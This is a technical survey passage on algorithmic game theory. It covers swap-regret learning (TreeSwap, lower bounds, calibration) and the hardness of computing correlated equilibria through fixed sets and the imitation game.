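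After polynomially many steps, solving a small zero-sum game gives the weights for combining the product distributions into an equilibrium, as in Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's algorithm. The total running time is polynomial in the number of players, d, k and log(1/ε). The players' strategy sets can be any convex sets for which an algorithm can test membership, and the algorithm must be able to compute each gᵢ from the other players' strategies. Payoffs must be linear in each player's own strategy, and Anagnostides and colleagues explain why the method fails for general concave payoffs.

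For polynomials of degree ℓ, k is d^O(ℓ) and no longer depends on the depth of the tree. The set also contains polynomials that send pure strategies to mixed ones, which the decision-tree method had to leave out. Because the algorithm evaluates deviations only at the corners of the strategy sets, it also works if the deviations are defined only there. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) uses a stronger condition, which constrains convex functions as well as linear ones, to define convex expected fixed points.

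The algorithm is slow in practice. It runs an ellipsoid method for every player at each step of an outer ellipsoid method, and the 2025 paper does not optimize the polynomials in the running time. The paper lists practical algorithms that avoid the ellipsoid method among its open problems.

### Learning, and the limits of learning

The learner in the 2025 paper adapts the shell algorithm of Daskalakis and colleagues, replacing fixed points with expected fixed points. Anagnostides, Farina and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Normal Form*, point out that simply iterating φ can serve as the semi-separation oracle. If the iterates ever leave X, the last point inside X gives the cut.

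The average regret after T rounds is at most poly(k)/√T, so the learner reaches average regret ε after poly(d, k)/ε² rounds. Farina and Perdomo's forecasting approach also covers low-degree polynomial deviations.

In 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues improved the regret bound by extending their response-based algorithm to low-dimensional deviations. In each round's zero-sum game, the learner must now choose a distribution over strategies instead of a single strategy. The payoff of a single strategy x depends on m(x), which is nonlinear, so the minimax theorem does not apply to single strategies. Expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities, so the theorem applies to distributions.

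The algorithm also keeps profile swap regret low, so no opponent can exploit the learner for long. Anagnostides and colleagues call the corresponding equilibrium the strongest known to be efficiently computable in general convex games. This result assumes that the learner can solve the zero-sum game. It is not known when an oracle for X is enough to do so, since the learner optimises over all distributions on X.

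No learner can escape a polynomial dependence on k. The 2025 lower bound starts from a known result for normal-form games, which says that an adversary can keep the average swap regret above order 1/log⁶T for as long as T is below a quarter of the number of actions. Zhang and colleagues use √k actions and make any others worthless. The relevant swaps are then stochastic matrices with √k rows and √k columns, which have k entries. A further reduction hides these actions in a sequential decision problem whose dimension d is only polylogarithmic in k. The result is that for some k-dimensional set of deviations, an adversary can keep the regret at ε or more whenever

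T < min{√k/4, exp(c · ε^(−1/6))},

where c is a constant. For small enough ε, the number of rounds must therefore grow at least like √k. If k is larger than every polynomial in d, so is the number of rounds, and in this sense the upper and lower bounds match up to the exponent of k.

The second term in the minimum makes the bound weak at ordinary accuracy. Suppose c is 1 and k = 10¹². The first term is then 250,000 rounds, while the second is about 9 rounds at ε = 0.01. The first term is the smaller of the two only when ε is below about 0.0000003. The lower bound therefore does not rule out learners that handle very large deviation sets when ε is fixed and moderate.

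The lower bound is also for the worst set of deviations of each dimension, and some large sets are easy. For example, Farina and Perdomo's method covers some infinite-dimensional classes, because the size of the functions matters there instead of the number of coefficients. *Exact-Form Regret for Gradient Descent, Mirror Descent and Follow-the-Regularized-Leader* (2026) shows that ordinary gradient descent keeps regret low against another large set, the deviations that move each strategy towards the minimum of some function, with a penalty for moving far. Nobody knows how to get this guarantee from low-degree polynomials.

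## Learning against all swap deviations

The algorithms so far search over the deviations in Φ, so they slow down as deviations take more coefficients to describe. When Φ contains every function from X to itself, no finite number of coefficients can describe them all. On a polytope with N corners, Blum and Mansour's algorithm still works but needs about N log N/ε² rounds. In 2007 Blum and Mansour asked whether a learner who plays probability distributions could need far fewer rounds.

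In 2023 two groups independently showed that it could, using essentially the same algorithm, now known as TreeSwap. Peng and Rubinstein, in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, built it from multiplicative weights. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, showed that any learner with low external regret can replace multiplicative weights. TreeSwap never represents a deviation or computes a fixed point.

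### Layers of ordinary learners

A learner with low external regret can still have high swap regret, because its strategy keeps changing and a deviation can replace each strategy with a different one. Suppose the learner instead updates only once every M rounds, using the average payoff vector of those rounds. It then plays one strategy throughout each block, so a deviation can only replace it with one other strategy. A second learner that restarts in every block and updates every round will do almost as well as that replacement. The second learner's strategy also keeps changing, but we can slow it down in turn and add a third, faster learner.

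TreeSwap stacks K such learners. Anagnostides, Farina and Zhang (2026), in *TreeSwap*, number the layers from 0 to K − 1. Layer k updates every M^k rounds and restarts after M updates, so a full run takes M^K rounds. With M = 3 and K = 2, the layers hold these strategies:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer 0** | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ |
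| **Layer 1** | s₁ | s₁ | s₁ | s₂ | s₂ | s₂ | s₃ | s₃ | s₃ |

Layer 0 restarts after rounds 3 and 6. Layer 1 moves from s₁ to s₂ after receiving the average payoff vector of rounds 1 to 3. In every round the learner plays the uniform distribution over the current strategies of all layers.

To bound the swap regret, suppose that payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and that each layer has average external regret at most ε between restarts. Let Pₖ be the average payoff of layer k's strategies over the whole run, and let Bₖ be the average payoff from playing the best fixed strategy in hindsight in each successive block of M^k rounds.

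Layer k keeps the same strategy throughout a block of M^k rounds, so no deviation can earn more than Bₖ on that layer. Between restarts, which are M^(k+1) rounds apart, layer k does almost as well as the best fixed strategy, so Pₖ ≥ Bₖ₊₁ − ε. The gain from any deviation on layer k is therefore at most

Bₖ − Pₖ ≤ Bₖ − Bₖ₊₁ + ε.

The learner gives each layer a weight of 1/K, so the total gain is at most

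(1/K) · [(B₀ − B₁) + (B₁ − B₂) + … + (B_{K−1} − B_K)] + ε = (B₀ − B_K)/K + ε ≤ 1/K + ε.

The intermediate terms cancel, and B₀ − B_K is at most 1 because payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If the number of rounds is not a power of M, Dagan and colleagues prove a slightly weaker bound of ε + 3/K.

In the earlier environment, three actions take turns paying 1. The best action in each round earns 1, so B₀ = 1. If M is a multiple of 3, the best fixed action in any longer block earns 1/3 per round on average, so B₁ and all later terms are 1/3. A deviation could gain up to 2/3 + ε on layer 0, but only ε on each of the others. Averaged over ten layers, the swap regret is at most ε + 0.067.

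The proof requires the learner to play a distribution over the K strategies, not their average. The average changes every round because layer 0 does. A deviation could therefore replace it with a different strategy each round, and the slow layers would no longer limit the gain.

### How many rounds it takes

On the simplex, multiplicative weights reaches an external regret of ε in about M = log N/ε² rounds. With K = 1/ε layers, TreeSwap therefore needs (log N/ε²)^O(1/ε) rounds, or (log N)^Õ(1/ε), where Õ hides logarithmic factors. For fixed ε, this is polynomial in log N, while Blum and Mansour's algorithm needs more than N rounds. TreeSwap also needs less computation, about N steps per round on average.

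TreeSwap improves on Blum and Mansour only when N is very large, because its number of rounds has 1/ε in the exponent. With N = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, M is about 700 and K is 10, so TreeSwap takes more than 10²⁸ rounds, compared with about 690,000 for Blum and Mansour. The table ignores constant factors, and it favours TreeSwap, whose guarantee with these settings is ε + 1/K = 2ε rather than ε.

| Number of strategies N | Blum and Mansour, ε = 0.25 | TreeSwap, ε = 0.25 | Blum and Mansour, ε = 0.1 | TreeSwap, ε = 0.1 |
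|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000** | 110,000 | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 690,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁸ |
| **2⁵⁰** | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 9 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10³⁵ |
| **2²⁰⁰** | 4 × 10⁶³ | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁶⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁴¹ |

The two algorithms break even at about 20 million strategies for ε = 0.25, and at about 10³⁵ for ε = 0.1. Dagan and colleagues say that, in general, there is an improvement when ε is much larger than log log N/log N.

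A learner who sees only the payoff of the action it played must try every action at least once. In this setting, Dagan and colleagues give a version that takes N · (log N/ε)^O(1/ε) rounds. For fixed ε, this bound grows slightly faster than N, whereas the bound for Ito's algorithm grows like N².

TreeSwap's guarantee depends only on how fast the underlying learner reduces its external regret, not on the number of strategies, so it also applies to some games with infinitely many actions. Infinite games do not always have even an approximate equilibrium. For example, if two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins, each can bring their chance of winning as close to 1 as they like against any fixed strategy by naming a large enough number. Dagan and colleagues proved that approximate correlated equilibria do exist, for every ε > 0, in games with payoffs of 0 and 1 and finite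 Littlestone dimension, which measures how many mistakes an adversary can force on a learner.

### Approximate correlated equilibria in game trees

In a game tree, log N is at most of order d, and CFR keeps external regret low in time polynomial in d. If every player runs TreeSwap with CFR in each layer, their average play is an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium after d^Õ(1/ε) rounds. This gives a PTAS for correlated equilibrium with all swap deviations, where earlier algorithms took exponential time. Researchers had often conjectured that the problem was intractable, which was one motive for studying weaker concepts such as the EFCE.

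Peng and Rubinstein run multiplicative weights directly on the exponentially many plans. They show how to draw, in polynomial time, a plan with probability proportional to exp(η · its total payoff). A mediator can therefore use the history of play to sample recommendations.

The same approach reduces the lookups and communication needed in two-player games. For fixed ε, the algorithm finds an approximate correlated equilibrium by reading only about N of the 2N² payoffs in the table, up to logarithmic factors, because the players can estimate their payoff vectors from a few sampled actions of the opponent. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium requires about N² lookups. If each player knows only their own payoffs, (log N)^O(1/ε) bits of communication are enough, whereas earlier protocols used about N bits. In Peng and Rubinstein's protocol, only the first player runs the learning algorithm.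 Each round, the first player sends a small sample of actions and the second plays a best response to it, which leaves the second player with almost no swap regret.

### Why learners need many rounds

TreeSwap's exponential dependence on 1/ε is largely unavoidable. Dagan and colleagues showed that, on the simplex, an adversary can force average swap regret of order 1/log⁵T for any T below N/4. This holds even when the adversary must fix its (random) payoffs before play begins and the learner may play probability distributions.

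The construction organises the actions in a binary tree, unrelated to a game tree, with one leaf for each round. In round t the adversary draws one node from the path between the root and the t-th leaf from the left, with probabilities proportional to 1, 2, 3 and so on from the root down. The action at that node has payoff 1 and all other actions have payoff 0.

Suppose the learner plays the leaf at the end of the current path. With a million rounds, the path has 21 nodes and the leaf has reward 1 with probability 1/11. Each leaf is on the path for only one round, so a deviation chosen in hindsight can replace it with the action that had reward 1 in that round.

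If the learner plays a node higher up, the next node on the path gives a reward slightly more often. But a deviation must always replace the node with the same action, and the node's left child is on the path for only half as long as the node, so a learner who plays the node for the whole period incurs no regret from it.

To prevent this, the adversary gives each node two actions. When the path moves from the node's left half to its right half, a coin toss decides whether the second action replaces the first for the rest of the period. If it does, the first action gives a reward only while the left child is on the path, and the left child gives rewards more often in those rounds. With probability 1/4, the node switches actions but its left child does not, and then replacing the node's first action with the left child's first action increases the learner's reward. The learner must choose its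 strategy for the first half before the toss. The tree has about 2T nodes with two actions each, so the argument needs about 4T actions.

When T exceeds N/4, the adversary repeats each path for a batch of rounds, and the swap regret is at least of order √(N/T), up to logarithmic factors. So for small ε, Blum and Mansour's algorithm is close to optimal even when regret is measured on probabilities, a case that Ito's lower bound does not cover.

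Peng and Rubinstein proved a stronger lower bound of order 1/log T, which holds until T is almost as large as N. A learner therefore needs at least exp(Ω(1/ε)) rounds or nearly N rounds, whichever is fewer, to bring its average swap regret below ε. Their adversary also visits the leaves of a tree in order, with two actions at each leaf. During a visit, both actions give rewards at random, one slightly more often than the other, and the visit is too short for the learner to tell them apart reliably. After the visit, both give a reward of −1 for the rest of the game. Actions at later leaves give a small reward, which is larger the closer they are to the current leaf in the tree. The adversary also skips random parts of the tree, so it may never visit the leaf of an action the learner plays early, and the learner would then have done better with an action closer to the current leaf.

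### The lower bound for sequential games

These bounds do not immediately apply to game trees, where payoffs must be linear in the d coordinates of a plan. If one plan has a payoff of 1, plans that differ from it in only a few decisions usually have payoffs close to 1. A learner could use this similarity to find good plans faster than it could find good actions on a simplex.

Anagnostides and colleagues show in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that this does not help enough. For arbitrarily large game trees, an adversary with linear payoffs can keep the expected swap regret of every learner at ε or more for

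exp(Ω(min{d^(1/14), ε^(−1/6)}))

rounds. The proof uses no complexity assumption, so it applies even to learners with unlimited computing power. Daskalakis, Farina, Golowich, Sandholm and Zhang first posted the theorem in 2024 as *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games*.

The learner first chooses one of k branches of the tree. The environment then asks one of n questions, and the learner answers yes or no. A plan therefore consists of a branch and n answers, with the answers written as a list of n signs. The adversary also chooses a plan in each round. The learner's payoff is 0 if the two branches differ. If they are the same, it is the fraction of answers that match minus the fraction that don't.

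Two random lists of signs agree on about half of the questions, so their payoff against each other is close to 0 and, as vectors, they are almost orthogonal. If n = 10,000 and we draw ten billion random lists, then with probability 98 per cent every pair has a payoff between −0.1 and 0.1.

The proof therefore assigns each of the N actions in the simplex construction its own random plan. When the simplex adversary would assign payoff 1 to action a, the new adversary plays the plan for a. A learner gets 1 for playing the same plan and almost 0 for playing the plan for any other action. These payoffs are almost the same as in the simplex game, although they are linear in d coordinates and d is only polynomial in log N.

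The learner can also play plans that belong to no action, for instance by answering each question as the majority of 101 earlier plans on the same branch did. Such a plan would earn about 0.08 against each of those 101 plans. These gains cannot build up, because the simplex adversary moves through each level of its binary tree from left to right and never returns to an action it has left. Each level has its own branch, so on each branch only the latest of the earlier plans can still add to the learner's payoff. The learner also cannot deliberately resemble the adversary's future plans, because they are random and independent of everything it has seen.

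Any learner on the tree can therefore be translated into a learner on the simplex. When the tree learner plays a plan that gets reward β against the latest of the adversary's plans that it resembles, the simplex learner plays the corresponding action with probability β, and otherwise plays an action that always gets zero reward. Both learners get nearly the same reward, and deviations that help the simplex learner also help the tree learner. Since the simplex learner must have high swap regret, the tree learner must too.

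The exponent 14 comes from the required accuracy. In the version of the simplex bound where only one action gives a reward in each round, the regret is of order 1/k⁶, where k is of order log N. The overlaps between random plans must be smaller than this regret, which takes about k¹² · log N questions per branch, so d is about log¹⁴N in total.

The theorem rules out a learner whose number of rounds is polynomial in both d and 1/ε, but its lower bound is weak at practical sizes. If the hidden constant were 1, the bound for a tree with a million coordinates would be only about 15 rounds. The bound is also far below TreeSwap's d^Õ(1/ε) rounds.

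### Forecasting many quantities at once

Algorithms that minimise swap regret can also produce calibrated forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on 100 days, and it rains on 50 of them. Each day's loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for rain and 0 otherwise. The forecasts of 0.3 have a total loss of 29. Replacing them all with 0.5 would reduce it to 25. The difference of 4 is 100 · (0.5 − 0.3)², so swap regret under this loss measures how far the forecasts are from the observed frequencies.

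In calibration, the strategies are the possible forecasts, and TreeSwap can be used even though there are infinitely many of them. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) derives calibration algorithms from TreeSwap. Each layer's learner can forecast the average outcome since its last restart.

Older methods needed exponentially many rounds in the number of quantities d. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (Peng, 2025) gives a method that is polynomial in d for fixed ε and takes only about d · log(1/ε) steps per round. When exactly one of d outcomes occurs, such as one of d teams winning a league, the method needs d^Õ(1/ε²) rounds. The exponent is larger than TreeSwap's because an average forecasting error of ε corresponds to a squared error, and so a swap regret, of about ε². *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from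 Harmonic Weights* (2026) gives a method that needs d^O(1/ε) rounds when d events can occur together, such as rain in each of d cities.

Peng also showed that no forecaster can guarantee calibration in a number of rounds polynomial in both d and 1/ε. Fishelson and colleagues strengthened this to an exponential lower bound, using the theorem for sequential games. Best responses to calibrated forecasts of the payoff vector have low swap regret, so calibration in too few rounds would contradict that theorem. The simplex bound would give only linear dependence on the dimension, because it holds up to N/4 rounds and the payoff vector of a game with N actions has N coordinates.

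### Learning is not the only way to compute

These lower bounds apply to a learner who does not know which payoffs will come next, whereas an algorithm that computes an equilibrium centrally knows the whole game. For example, we can turn the hard tree into a two-player game in which both players choose plans. The first player's payoff is the one defined above, and the second player always gets 0. The second player is indifferent among all plans, so they can play the adversary's sequence. The first player then can't keep their swap regret low in polynomially many rounds. Yet an equilibrium is easy to find, because a mediator can recommend one fixed plan to both players that gives the first player 1, the highest possible payoff.

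The theorem also does not address the case where all players use the same learning algorithm. In normal-form games, regret can fall much faster in that case than against an adversary.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, give a case where the gap between computing and learning is much wider. They define an information-value-free equilibrium as a correlated equilibrium in which every player has some fixed action that would earn at least as much as following the advice. The mediator's equilibrium in Chicken is not one, because a driver gets 5 by following the advice and 4⅔ from the best fixed action. Every Nash equilibrium is one, because a player's advice then gives no information about what the others will do.

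These equilibria are easy to compute in a two-player game given as a payoff table. If one knew which fixed action was best for each player, the conditions would be linear. An algorithm can therefore solve one linear program for each pair of fixed actions, or four programs for Chicken. At least one of these programs has a solution because a Nash equilibrium exists.

To learn such an equilibrium, a player would need low swap regret and, at the same time, must not do noticeably better than the best fixed action. Hartline and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a player who has three actions and an environment with two states:

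| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | 1/2 | −1 | 0 |
| **State 2** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The environment stays in state 1 for the first half of the T rounds and in state 2 for the second half. No fixed action earns more than 0 in total. Ignoring small errors, a learner with no swap regret must play A throughout the first half, because the environment might never change state. In the second half, it can play A for at most T/4 rounds before it would regret not having played C instead. It must play B in the remaining rounds, since replacing C with B would be profitable in state 2. The learner therefore earns at least

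(1/2) · (T/2) − T/4 + T/4 = T/4,

which is 1/4 per round more than any fixed action.

The theorem replaces the environment with another learner. A learner is smooth if it shifts only gradually from one action to another that is slightly better. Multiplicative weights, gradient ascent and the Blum–Mansour versions of both are smooth. If the opponent is smooth, there are games in which its slow shift works like the change of state above. In these games, whichever no-swap-regret algorithm the player uses, the history of play stays at least a constant distance from every information-value-free equilibrium.

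The restriction to smooth learners matters because some older procedures that aren't smooth can eventually reach a Nash equilibrium. They guess a strategy profile and test whether it is an equilibrium, which takes exponentially many rounds. Hartline and colleagues leave open whether some learner that isn't smooth could succeed in polynomially many rounds.

An equilibrium concept can thus be hard to learn and still easy to compute, so the lower bounds on swap regret do not settle the complexity of computing correlated equilibria. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* proved in October 2026 that the problem is PPAD-hard for games on general polytopes. For game trees, nobody knows whether a centralized algorithm can do better than the PTAS.

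## Hardness of correlated equilibrium with large strategy sets

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden raised the question of games whose players have exponentially many strategies, but for the next 18 years nobody could prove that finding a correlated equilibrium in such games was PPAD-hard. This was largely because any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium.

The hardness proofs for Nash equilibrium use games whose equilibria encode the fixed points of a function f. Suppose f has fixed points at 0.2 and 0.8, and each corresponds to a Nash equilibrium in which a player plays that number. If a mediator tosses a coin to choose between the two equilibria, the result is a correlated equilibrium in which the player's average strategy is 0.5, which may not be a fixed point of f. Anagnostides and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, the convexity of the set of correlated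 equilibria rules out every existing technique for proving PPAD-hardness.

In 2026 they got around this by examining the individual strategies that the mediator recommends instead of the average. Their argument applies to algorithms that return the equilibrium as a list of profiles that is not too long. Earlier hardness results also depended on the output format.

### Mixtures of few product distributions

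T rounds of independent learning produce a mixture of T product distributions, so learners can't reach equilibrium in few rounds if equilibria that mix few product distributions are hard to find. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, used this connection to show that independent learners in a Markov game can't all achieve low regret in polynomial time unless every PPAD problem can be solved efficiently. In a Markov game, play moves through a sequence of states that all players can see. The current state and the players' actions determine the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state.

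Roughly, players repeat a game whose Nash equilibria are hard to find, and in each play of the repeated game they follow one of T product distributions drawn by a mediator. A deviating player can watch the opponent's actions and infer which distribution the mediator drew. Identifying one of a million distributions takes only 20 bits of information, so after enough rounds the player can predict the opponent almost as well as if they had known the draw. If best responses to these predictions still bring no gain, the players must be close to a Nash equilibrium of the hard game in some round. This deviation doesn't use the mediator's advice, so even a coarse correlated equilibrium of this form is hard to find.

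The problem is easy without the limit on length, because a mediator can then draw fresh correlated actions in every state. This amounts to mixing exponentially many product distributions.

Two 2024 papers, one by Anagnostides and three co-authors and the other by Peng and Rubinstein, proved similar results for game trees. In a tree, the ellipsoid method finds a coarse correlated equilibrium that mixes polynomially many product distributions, so the 2024 results can apply only to shorter mixtures. The 2026 theorems concern full correlated equilibrium and hold for mixtures of any fixed polynomial length.

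### Fixed sets

A fixed set of a function f is a finite set of points, each of which is a weighted average of values of f at points in the set. A single fixed point is a fixed set, and so is a cycle, in which f sends each point to the next and the last back to the first.

Other fixed sets are neither. On the interval from 0 to 1, let f(x) = 4x − 1.5, cut off at 0 and 1. Its fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. The set {0.4, 0.6} contains none of them, but f(0.4) = 0.1 and f(0.6) = 0.9, and

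0.4 = 5/8 · 0.1 + 3/8 · 0.9 and 0.6 = 3/8 · 0.1 + 5/8 · 0.9.

The weights are the transition probabilities of a Markov chain on the set. Here the chain stays at its current point with probability 5/8 and moves to the other with probability 3/8. In an ε-fixed set, each point may miss its weighted average, as long as the average distance, weighted by the chain's stationary distribution, is at most ε. Distances are scaled so that any two points of the cube are at most 1 apart.

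There is an equivalent definition in terms of distributions. A convex expected fixed point of f is a distribution over x for which

E[Q(x)] ≤ E[Q(f(x))]

for every convex function Q. An approximate version allows an error of ε for functions Q that change no faster than x does. The expected fixed points used for low-dimensional deviations satisfy this condition only for linear Q, which means that x and f(x) have the same mean. Suppose f sends every point to 1/2 and the distribution is a fair coin toss between 0 and 1. The means agree, but the convex function |x − 1/2| averages 1/2 before f acts and 0 afterwards, so this is not a convex expected fixed point. Under the stronger condition, the images must be at least as spread out as the original points.

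The stationary distribution of a fixed set's chain is a convex expected fixed point. Each x in the set is an average of images, so by convexity Q(x) is at most the same average of Q at those images. Averaging over the stationary distribution gives the inequality. Anagnostides and colleagues prove the converse by linear programming duality. The equivalence matters because a polynomial-time algorithm finds ordinary expected fixed points to high accuracy, while convex ones are as hard to find as fixed points.

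### The imitation game

Two players choose points x and y in the cube [0, 1]^d, with payoffs

u₁(x, y) = −|x − y|² and u₂(x, y) = −|y − f(x)|².

Row chooses a point x and tries to match Column's point y, while Column tries to match f(x). In a Nash equilibrium, x = y and y = f(x), so x is a fixed point of f. Game theorists had long used this game to link Nash equilibria with fixed points.

A player penalised by squared distance from a target does best by playing the mean of that target, given their recommendation. In a correlated equilibrium, every recommended x is therefore the mean of y given x, and every recommended y is the mean of f(x) given y. Each x is then a weighted average of the values of f at points recommended to Row, so those points form a fixed set.

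For the function above, the following distribution is an exact correlated equilibrium:

| | Column plays 0.3 | Column plays 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 0.4** | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| **Row plays 0.6** | 1/8 | 3/8 |

When the mediator tells Row to play 0.4, Column plays 0.3 with probability 3/4 and 0.7 with probability 1/4, so the mean is 0.4. When the mediator tells Column to play 0.3, f(x) is 0.1 with probability 3/4 and 0.9 with probability 1/4, so the mean is 0.3. The other two cases are symmetric. Neither player can gain by deviating, even though the mediator never recommends a fixed point.

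The reduction also works for approximate equilibria. If Row's recommendation differs from the mean of y, switching to the mean gains exactly the squared distance between them. Anagnostides and colleagues use this to show that the points recommended to Row in an ε-correlated equilibrium form a 2√ε-fixed set, with at most as many points as there are profiles on the list. Computing a correlated equilibrium of the imitation game is therefore at least as hard as computing a fixed set of f.

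### Running the function at several scales

It remains to show that fixed sets are hard to find. As the example shows, a fixed set of f need not contain a fixed point of f, so the proof constructs a different function whose fixed sets can be used to find fixed points of f.

Cycles are the easier case. Let f_α(x) = (1 − α)x + αf(x), which moves each point a fraction α of the way towards its image and has the same fixed points as f. If k points form a cycle of f_α, consecutive points are at most α apart, so any two points on the cycle are at most kα apart. The steps around the cycle add up to zero, so the displacements f(x) − x do too. If f is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that it stretches distances by at most a factor L, the displacements at any two points on the cycle differ by at most (L + 1)kα. Since they add up to zero, each has length at most (L + 1)kα. For L = 1 and cycles of up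 to 100 points, α = 1/20,000 guarantees that every point on the cycle is within 0.01 of its image.

Slowing f down does not help with other fixed sets. In the example, {0.4, 0.6} is a fixed set of f_α for every α. Only the transition probabilities change:

| α | Probability of moving to the other point |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% |
| 0.1 | 11.5% |
| 0.01 | 1.5% |

Anagnostides and colleagues therefore run f at several scales at once and require the same transition probabilities at every scale. They define a function g on lists of r points, one for each layer, that applies f_α with a different α in each layer. A fixed set of g consists of k such lists, and one Markov chain has to work in every layer.

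Suppose there are two lists and three layers, with the values of α in the table. If the chain moves with probability 37.5%, the layer with α = 0.01 mixes its two points so strongly that they must coincide at a fixed point. A probability of 11.5% suits the middle layer, but the points in the layer with α = 0.01 must again coincide. If the probability is 1.5%, each point in the layer with α = 1 is almost entirely its own image, so it lies within 0.015 of that image. In every case, some layer gives an exact or approximate fixed point.

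With more lists, the chain could have clusters within clusters and so avoid fixed points in several layers. Entropy limits how often it can do this. Start the chain at one list, let it run for a while, and measure the entropy of where it ends up. The entropy rises with the length of the run but can't exceed log k. If each layer corresponds to a longer run than the last, some layer raises the entropy by at most (log k)/r. In that layer, the proof goes as follows:

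1. Over a run much shorter than 1/α steps, the average position hardly changes, because f_α moves points by at most α. The chain is stationary, so this also limits how widely the points it reaches can be scattered.
2. The entropy hardly rises between this short run and one much longer than 1/α steps, so the points that the chain reaches in the long run are also close together.
3. Over the long run, the average displacement must be close to zero, or it would carry the average position out of the cube. Points that are close together have similar displacements, so each displacement is small, and f has an approximate fixed point.

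The number of layers therefore only has to grow with log k. Each layer's α is smaller than the last by a constant factor, so the required accuracy is a power of 1/k. If the number of layers had to grow with k itself, the accuracy would have to be exponentially small.

The constants are enormous. For L = 2, a fixed-point error of 0.1 and lists of up to 1,000 points, the paper's formulas give about 1.3 million layers and an accuracy of roughly 10^(−10,000,000). Anagnostides and colleagues disclose that an AI model, GPT-6.0 Astra, supplied the multi-scale argument, which they then simplified and rewrote.

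### The theorems and their conditions

Finding even a rough fixed point of a Lipschitz function on [0, 1]^d is PPAD-hard, so these reductions make finding a correlated equilibrium PPAD-hard. Precisely, for every C ≥ 1 there is a c > 0 such that the following problem is PPAD-hard: given a two-player game on [0, 1]^d in which each payoff is a concave quadratic function of the player's own strategy, find a d^(−c)-correlated equilibrium on at most d^C profiles. Since every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, this problem is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, and the two problems are equivalent up to polynomial factors. Any mixture of Nash equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, so finding such a mixture is hard under the same conditions.

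A second theorem, which requires no complexity assumption, states that an algorithm that can only look up payoffs needs 2^Ω(d/log d) lookups to find such an equilibrium with probability at least 2/3. This follows from an older result that finding an approximate fixed point of a function takes exponentially many evaluations.

Both theorems limit the length of the list, and without that limit fixed sets are easy to compute. The iteration that finds expected fixed points in 1/ε steps also produces an ε-fixed set, because the intermediate terms cancel for every convex Q. This is an FPTAS, but at accuracy d^(−c) it produces about d^c points. In the theorem, c is much larger than C, so this list is far too long to count as a solution.

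Unless every PPAD problem is easy, the theorem therefore rules out algorithms that run in time polynomial in d and log(1/ε), because the lists they return would stay short however large c is. It does not rule out an FPTAS for correlated equilibrium, which could return longer lists as ε shrinks. On general convex sets, the best known algorithm is the PTAS from swap-regret learning.

The theorem also applies to algorithms that return a sampler instead of a list, if the sampler draws from at most K points and the accuracy is K^(−c). In that case, two samples are enough to find an approximate fixed point with probability at least 3/4, after checking every layer. The hardness extends to exponentially large K, but it then requires exponentially small accuracy.

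The theorems first appeared online on 20 October 2026 in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*. On 17 November the same six researchers added them to their longer paper, *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*. The earlier version of that paper had shown only that computing a correlated equilibrium of a concave quadratic game is at least as hard as finding a fixed point of a contraction.

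### From quadratic payoffs to polytope games

In the imitation game, payoffs are quadratic in a player's own strategy. In game trees and most other games with large strategy sets, payoffs are linear, so they cannot include the quadratic penalty. Anagnostides and colleagues move the penalty from the payoffs into the strategy sets.

In one dimension, Row's payoff is

−(x − y)² = 2xy − x² − y².

Row has no influence on y², and 2xy is already linear in x, so only x² is a problem. The new game gives Row an additional coordinate t, which Row pays for and which must be at least about x². Linear inequalities can enforce this with a few more coordinates:

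w₁ ≤ 2x, w₁ ≤ 2(1 − x), w₂ ≤ 2w₁, w₂ ≤ 2(1 − w₁), t ≥ x − w₁/4 − w₂/16.

Row wants t to be small, so Row makes w₁ and w₂ as large as possible. At x = 0.3, this gives w₁ = 0.6, w₂ = 0.8 and t = 0.1, while x² is 0.09. Each further coordinate of this kind divides the largest possible error by four. With ten coordinates, the error is below 0.0000003 and the curve has 1,024 straight pieces.

The function f also has to become linear in each player's strategy. The construction starts from a polynomial f of constant degree and gives each factor of a term to a different player. For example, x₁³ becomes a product of three numbers, chosen by three players who are rewarded for copying x. Row is rewarded for matching the copies, which keeps them all close together. The number of players is constant because the degree is, but the paper's parameters make it larger than 2,000.

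The resulting theorem applies to games in which each strategy set is a polytope given by a list of inequalities and each payoff is linear in each player's strategy. If N is the length of the game's description and ε is exponentially small in N, computing an ε-correlated equilibrium supported on at most N^C profiles is PPAD-hard.

The accuracy has to be that small because of how f encodes a hard problem. Each of the d coordinates of f recomputes one gate of a circuit with feedback loops, as in the hardness proof for fixed points of quadratic maps. Distance in the cube is an average over coordinates, so the fixed-point error can be small even when one gate is badly violated. The proof therefore makes the fixed-point error about 1/d. The number of layers then grows at least like d², and the accuracy shrinks exponentially with the number of layers.

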